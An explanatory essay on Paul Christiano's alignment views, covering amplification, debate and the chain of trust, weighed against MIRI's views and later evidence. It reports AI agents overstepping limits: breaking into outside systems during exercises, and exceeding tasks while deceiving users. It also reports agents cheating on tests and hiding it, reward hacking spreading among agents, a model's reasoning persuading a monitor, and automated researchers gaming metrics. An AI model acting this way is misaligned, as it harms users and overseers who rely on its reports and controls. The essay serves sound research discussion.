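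Corrigibility, which Christiano preferred to exact human values as a target, also makes these systems easier to align. He found it easier to imagine "be really helpful and don't kill everyone" holding up in unfamiliar situations than an exact notion of what is good. People can also retrain a corrigible system that goes slightly wrong. Evolution couldn't correct humans in this way because their environment changed much faster than their genes.

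### A chain of trust

People at MIRI found this unconvincing because they imagined slow, comparatively ignorant humans trying to adjust something much smarter than themselves. Christiano answered that humans would do the adjusting only at first. Later, each generation of AI would do most of the work of training the next, and this oversight would get faster as the AI did. What a human would have said would remain the only source of ground truth, even if people eventually stopped asking humans.

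Christiano imagined people no longer giving any input after 2042. They could stop then only if they already had a system they robustly trusted to do well by human standards. That system would not have trained on anything that happens in 2043, so it couldn't keep running forever. It would have to be reliable enough to help train the system for 2043, which would help train the one after that. AI Impacts describes the same difference in ambition, with MIRI wanting a guarantee that nobody ever creates an unaligned intelligence and Christiano wanting to leave the next generation of intelligences in at least as good a position as humans were in when they built them.

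Small risks can add up over a chain like this. If each of 50 handovers has an independent 99% chance of preserving alignment, all of them succeed with probability $0.99^{50}$, or about 60%. The odds are much better if later systems can find and repair earlier mistakes, and much worse if a subtly misaligned system trains its successors to share its flaw. Christiano's argument depends on repair being more common, but he doesn't really establish that in the interview.

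### His odds, and the view that it will be fine

Christiano thought it somewhat more likely than not that people could align prosaic AI. When Wiblin asked him to imagine looking back from 50 years in the future, Christiano gave a 50–60% chance that his view would seem clearly right compared with MIRI's, and a 10–20% chance of the reverse, in which case his presence in the debate would have made things worse. That leaves 20–40% for less clear outcomes, including both sides being wrong in important ways.

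He still supported MIRI's work, though he guessed it was several times less effective at answering the questions he cared about than research aimed directly at them. He also said his views were radically closer to MIRI's than almost anyone else's in machine learning.

Many machine-learning researchers held neither view and expected people to solve alignment in the normal course of building AI. Christiano thought this view might well look fine in retrospect, but he couldn't see how anyone could be confident of it. Whether he gave it a 20% or 50% chance of being right made little difference to what he should do.

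It would matter much more to MIRI. Christiano cited Yudkowsky's essay on the logistic success curve, which argues that ordinary improvements are nearly worthless when success is very unlikely. Doubling the odds of success raises a 50% chance to 67%, but it raises a 0.01% chance only to 0.02%. So someone who thinks the situation is almost hopeless will ignore many sensible measures. If they thought there was even a 20% chance that the machine-learning researchers were right, many of those measures would become worthwhile.

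### What machine learning produced

Prosaic AI has turned out to be the right case to study. Today's leading systems are large neural networks that developers train by gradient descent, first to predict text and then to score well on tasks. They fit Christiano's description of the black box. Developers didn't need anything like 20 orders of magnitude more computing to get this far, partly because their models learn from human writing, which gives them a great deal of human thinking that evolution had to produce from scratch.

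MIRI has become more pessimistic. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argues that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone will die. The argument from evolution is still central to their case. They say that developers grow these systems instead of designing them, and don't get the goals they train for. In 2018 MIRI hoped to find a better way to build AI, but Yudkowsky and Soares now want an international agreement to stop building it.

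Today's evidence cannot settle a claim about superintelligence. But Christiano said in 2019 that his views might change depending on whether future AIs become deceptive and how they respond to simple oversight, and there is now some evidence on both.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into outside computer systems during security exercises. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. In the most worrying incident, Claude Mythos 5 kept stating that it was in a simulation despite clear evidence that it wasn't. When researchers re-ran parts of the transcript with stronger hints that the systems were real, its behaviour changed little, and it stopped only when they made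 the evidence unambiguous.

This partly supports MIRI's argument about unfamiliar situations. Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal this behavior because nobody had tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. A search for failures works only if someone thinks of the right situation to test. However, the models were still pursuing the task they had been given, and Anthropic found no sign that they tried to hide their actions. That looks more like recklessness than a secret goal. Anthropic was assessing its own models, though it has also given the independent evaluator METR access to investigate.

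The aftermath looks better for Christiano. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic also found that more alignment training reduced the biased reasoning behind the incident. This is the kind of learning from failures that he hoped for. But the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated, so it's hard to know how often they would do so in a real one.

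The catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which AI agents clearly acted against a user's intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and used some deception. Because the catalogue includes only bad behaviour, it shows that models can deceive people but not how often they do.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8%. Such large differences suggest that developers have a lot of control over this behaviour. That supports Christiano's view, and perhaps supports even more strongly the view that ordinary practice will be enough for alignment.

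The UK government's AI Security Institute found something similar in its security tests. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tried to cheat some of the time, with no clear trend with capability, and concludes that training methods matter a lot. But models didn't reliably admit to cheating when asked, and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. Low cheating rates on tests like these are therefore only weak evidence that a model is trying to do what people want. The model could instead have learned which kinds of cheating people catch.

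Results on the chain of trust have been the least encouraging. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Christiano needs groups of AI systems to be at least as trustworthy as their members, and these groups were often much less so. However, the agents were doing tasks together, not training their successors, and developers could keep overseers from seeing each other's bad examples. Anthropic found a related problem when testing a monitor that reads models' written reasoning. The monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning persuaded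 the monitor that nothing was real.

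## Amplification, debate and the work he asked listeners to do

People can't reliably score an AI that understands more than they do, and Christiano's two training schemes are meant to get around this. He imagined an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with physics that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse and permanently give up everything the AI could do that they don't understand. A company could instead reward its AI for results such as profit, but Christiano had serious safety concerns about that. He wanted people to reward a decision because they understand why it is good.

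### Iterated amplification

Christiano noticed that most alignment methods implicitly require an overseer who understands what the AI is doing. He therefore split the problem into producing an overseer smarter than the AI and using that overseer to train the AI. Iterated amplification is meant to produce the overseer.

At first the AI is weak, so a human can train it alone. Once it is useful, the human works with several copies of it, and this group is a stronger overseer than the human was. The group trains a better AI, the human works with copies of that one, and the process repeats:

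$$A_{n+1}=\mathrm{Distil}(\mathrm{Amplify}(H,A_n))$$

$H$ is the human and $A_n$ is the AI after $n$ rounds. $\mathrm{Amplify}(H,A_n)$ is the human working with several copies of $A_n$. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the simplest version, in which a human answers a question with access to the model. $\mathrm{Distil}$ means training a single AI to do alone what the group does together, either by imitating the group's answers or by earning its approval. The distilled AI is faster than the group, which makes it practical to put several copies of it into the next group.

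If the human always asks three subquestions and $A_0$ is useless, then $A_1$ imitates one person, $A_2$ imitates a person with three assistants, and $A_{10}$ approximates a hierarchy of $(3^{10}-1)/2=29{,}524$ people, which nobody ever has to assemble.

Christiano gave the example of an AI that thinks for two seconds before each decision and is overseen by a team of 20 copies, which also get two seconds each. He compared this to 20 people supervising one person who is very slightly smarter than they are. The copies are the AI as it was one step of gradient descent earlier, just before training adjusted its weights. Together they have 40 seconds of thinking to judge two seconds' worth, but this helps only if they can divide up the work well enough.

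The team's first job is to score the AI's actions, which it does by breaking the question of how good an action was into easier pieces. Training can't produce better decisions than the team can recognise, so the team has to be a better judge than the AI it trains. Its second job is to check that the AI will behave reliably in unfamiliar situations, for instance by inventing situations meant to make it misbehave or by examining how it thinks. Christiano said researchers understood this second job less well.

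MIRI objected that forming such a team is already the hard part of alignment, and Christiano accepted that nobody yet knew whether it would work. Others suspected that nobody could do the reliability job. Christiano agreed that it looked really hard, but he saw no fundamental reason it was impossible.

Some people doubted that such an elaborate scheme was necessary, because most of these difficulties arise with systems far smarter than people, and a weaker AI might be enough for a "pivotal act", a single action that substantially improves the world's position on alignment. Christiano didn't rule this out, but he wanted a scheme that would keep working however capable AI became. Still, he thought each extra task AI could help with would improve the odds of a good outcome a little.

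### Splitting up tasks

The first experiments on amplification appeared in the same month as the interview. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) trained a system on five toy problems. In one problem, the system is given a permutation $\sigma$, a rule that shuffles up to 64 items, and has to find where an item ends up after many shuffles. Since $\sigma^{2k}(x)=\sigma^k(\sigma^k(x))$, a question about 32 shuffles splits into two questions about 16. The system first learned to answer the easiest questions and used those answers to learn harder ones, without seeing the correct answers to the hard questions.

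The system learned all five tasks almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers, using about twice as much computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split up a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. This is a good result for the training method, but a hand-written program split up the questions. As Christiano and colleagues pointed out, their experiments don't show whether people can split up interesting real tasks.

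They were optimistic that people could. Their example was comparing two transit system designs. One copy of the AI might estimate the cost, another might assess how well each design serves particular groups, and a human would weigh the answers. The teamwork doesn't have to be efficient, because the AI can still learn from ten copies that do only 10% better than one. They also expected copies of an AI to avoid the politics and conflicting incentives of human organisations. That assumption looks less safe now that Vaid has found agents copying their teammates' cheating.

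Ought, a non-profit with Christiano on its board, planned to test whether a group of people, for example a hundred, could solve a hard problem if each saw only a small piece of it. Christiano described this as the main project gathering evidence on whether the team step works. He cared about small pieces mainly because it is easier to judge whether an AI has done a small task well. Ought later turned to building Elicit, a research assistant based on language models.

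### Debate

In debate, one AI makes a proposal and a second AI tells a human judge what is wrong with it. The first AI can argue that the criticism is flawed, the second can defend it, and so on until the judge picks a winner. Training rewards the winner. Christiano had developed the idea with Geoffrey Irving and Dario Amodei at OpenAI, and he thought it very likely that amplification and debate would either both work or both fail.

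A single debate can test many lines of argument. If there are 10 possible replies at each of 6 turns, there are $10^6$, or a million, possible lines, and the debaters play out only one. But the critic chose its replies to win, so if it still lost, it probably had no better line available. The judge has therefore learned something about the other 999,999 lines.

This has a precise form. Let $V$ be the judge's verdict on a question $x$ and a finished debate, with 1 meaning that the proposal stands. With perfect players, the proposal wins if

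$$\exists a_1\,\forall b_1\,\exists a_2\,\forall b_2\ldots\; V(x,a_1,b_1,a_2,b_2,\ldots)=1.$$

In words, the proposer has an opening argument $a_1$ such that, whatever the critic replies ($b_1$), the proposer has an answer $a_2$, and so on to the end. According to *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), the early theory assumed a human who can solve only problems in P, roughly those a computer can solve quickly, and an AI that can solve the hardest problems in PSPACE. Researchers believe PSPACE is far larger than P, and it includes working out who wins many board games under perfect play.

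Christiano's main worry was that debate may favour answers that are easy to defend over answers that are true. Each AI argues for whichever answer it expects to win, whether or not it is true, so if a slick soundbite beats an accurate answer, both will offer soundbites. He found it a surprising claim that the most truthful of all possible strategies would be the best one. Human bias worried him less, because the truth might have no advantage even with an unbiased judge if the subject is far too complex for the judge to understand.

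He hoped that judges above some level of ability would do better the longer a debate lasts. A careful judge can decide easy questions unaided, use those judgements to decide short debates, and use short debates to decide who won a long one, but a weak judge can't start this process. Christiano didn't know whether there is such a threshold or whether humans are above it. He imagined a smart person who knows no calculus judging two quantum physicists who disagree about a particle accelerator. He could see how it might work, but found it incredibly intimidating, and he thought society had a poor record of bridging such large gaps in expertise.

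Wiblin asked whether it would be useful to raise a judge's accuracy from 60% to 70% or 80%. Christiano answered that a judge who errs 40% of the time would be fine if the errors were random. True answers would still win more often than false ones, and training averages over many debates. With 101 independent verdicts at 60% accuracy, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if a judge is always wrong when a question depends on, for example, statistics, more verdicts only repeat the mistake, and the debaters learn to exploit it.

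### What tests of debate have found

The argument about a million lines assumes the critic can find the flaw in a bad proposal. In 2020, OpenAI researchers including Christiano found that it often can't. A dishonest debater can argue for a false claim in, say, a hundred plausible steps, one of which is wrong, and neither debater knows which. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false but can't show why. If it challenges a step at random, it has a 99% chance of picking a sound one. The researchers called this the problem of obfuscated arguments, and it is close to what Christiano had feared two years earlier.

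Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a partial solution in 2025. In their version of debate, one AI breaks a claim into pieces and the other estimates how likely each piece is to be true, so the second can express doubt without locating the error. They proved that an honest AI can win without using far more computation than its opponent, provided that small errors in the estimates don't change the final answer. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) credits their scheme with progress on obfuscated arguments.

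*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* objects that the existing theory leaves out training. Researchers have studied whether a judge can check the right answer, but not how to make sure a model learns to give it. This seems a serious gap, since Christiano proposed debate as a way to train AI.

Early experiments with human judges had mixed results. In 2022, two-turn debates didn't help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had judges answer questions about a story they couldn't read. The judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing from a single adviser who argued for a wrong answer half the time. These judges could easily have understood the story if they had been given it. Christiano's judge can't understand the subject, which is much harder for a debate to make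 up for.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) comes closer to the test he wanted. It covers five experiments with 507 people, on ten scientific and technological discoveries that take expertise to assess. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.61%. The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related topics, where accuracy rose from 50.56% to 58.43%, but the p-value was 1.0, so the rise is not evidence of an effect.

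Debate helped people, but they were still wrong more than 40% of the time. If they had two answers to choose from, their starting accuracy was worse than guessing, which suggests shared misconceptions rather than random mistakes. That would be the kind of error Christiano worried about. Encouragingly, judges who were highly confident after a debate were right more often.

Across more than 40 experiments with weaker AI models as judges, the same paper found no such benefit. That counts against any scheme in which AI eventually takes over the judging. However, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion, so the details of the setup probably matter a lot.

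### AI systems that do alignment research

Christiano expected AI to eventually do most of the work of aligning its successors. OpenAI made this an explicit goal in 2023 with its Superalignment project, which was meant to automate parts of alignment research. Jan Leike, who led the project, told 80,000 Hours about the plan shortly after OpenAI promised it over 20% of the company's computing power and set a four-year deadline. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024, but work on the idea continued.

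In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic gave AI agents a version of Christiano's problem, how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. They scored each method by how much of the performance gap it closed between the weak supervisor and a model trained on correct answers. Anthropic reports that the agents outperformed human researchers, closing 97% of the gap after 800 combined hours of work at a cost of about $18,000.

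*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents working on ten known failures of small open models, such as deception and sycophancy. The agents proposed training methods, tried each for about half an hour on one chip, and kept what worked. For all ten failures, their best methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 20% for human researchers, according to Anthropic's summary. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The 28 human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

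Another of their experiments looks a lot like one step of amplification. They had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model, which had Anthropic's full training. So a slightly weaker AI largely aligned a slightly stronger one, as Christiano had hoped. But the judgement of what counts as good behaviour had to come from the audit, whereas in his scheme it has to come from the overseers.

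AI still seems poor at this kind of judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had clear preferences. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Most models scored close to chance. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points. A commenter on *TASTE* objected that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that the model had used very little computation. But general ability doesn't seem to carry over to this task. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

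The study's results from human researchers are mildly encouraging for debate. The researchers first rated the proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs. Agreement rose from 53% before discussion to 68% for the ratings they felt strongly about afterwards. Some of the disagreements had arisen only because one person misread a proposal.

If AI is better at producing alignment research than at judging it, people have to catch the mistakes. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 2.4% of the agents' 1,601 methods, mostly agents rerunning the same method in the hope of a lucky score. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* reports that in a project by the group Arcadia Impact, a researcher who knew the task well didn't notice that an AI worker had spent some of its time gaming its metric. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research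 could convince people that a dangerously misaligned AI is safe, even if none of the AIs doing the research is trying to deceive them.

### The work he wanted people to do

Christiano thought developers would fairly soon be able to use amplification or debate to train a powerful AI, and that the hard part was finding out whether doing so was a good idea. Much of his career advice follows from this view.

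Christiano wanted engineers who were willing to spend some months learning machine learning. Even the nominal researchers on OpenAI's safety team spent much of their time setting up experiments and getting things to work. The engineering was also unusual because it involved human judges. A program can play millions of games of chess against itself, but a person can't judge millions of debates, so engineers would have to train models to predict what the judge would say.

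Other people could help without learning machine learning. Computer scientists could study which tasks people can split up and how to put the pieces back together. Philosophers could ask when debate leads to the truth, which Christiano didn't consider a question about computers. Both schemes also needed people to run experiments with human participants, which he said machine-learning researchers weren't very good at. This advice proved sound, since the later experiment with 507 people needed these skills and produced some of the most informative results so far.

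Many listeners had asked whether they should go into computer security. Christiano didn't think ordinary computer security deserved special priority, because solving alignment would give people trustworthy AI to defend their computers, and failing to solve it would leave them with worse problems. He was much keener on the security of machine-learning systems, because he expected most alignment problems to appear first as attacks. For example, an AI assistant that makes purchases might be slightly wrong about what its owner wants. In normal use this would cost a little money. But thousands of people would like the assistant to send them money, and they would look for the situations in which its mistake is most expensive.

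This was a good prediction. One of the ten failures that Chen and colleagues studied is prompt injection, in which an AI follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in the material it is reading. The attacker exploits the gap between what the AI does and what its user wants.

Christiano thought that where safety researchers should work depends on what they are trying to do. To develop an understanding of alignment, they need colleagues who are good at machine learning, but they don't have to be at the leading company. To make sure that a particular project uses that understanding, they have to be where people are building the most powerful AI, because he saw no other way for society's knowledge of alignment to affect what gets built. He hoped that safety researchers would gather there as the danger approached, and that companies would be eager to have them.

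On 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, gave the opposite advice in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He thinks it is absurd for companies to race to have untrustworthy models design their successors, and he is working on a different kind of AI built around an honest predictor.

Christiano's argument depends on safety researchers being able to change what their company does. If they can't, their presence mainly makes the company more capable and more respectable. He evidently hasn't given up on influence from within, since he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board the month before Bengio's essay, while saying the industry wasn't on track. But a board member has powers that an engineer doesn't. And by Christiano's account, people who leave can still do much of the research he asked for, including nearly all the work on task-splitting and debate that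 doesn't require machine learning.
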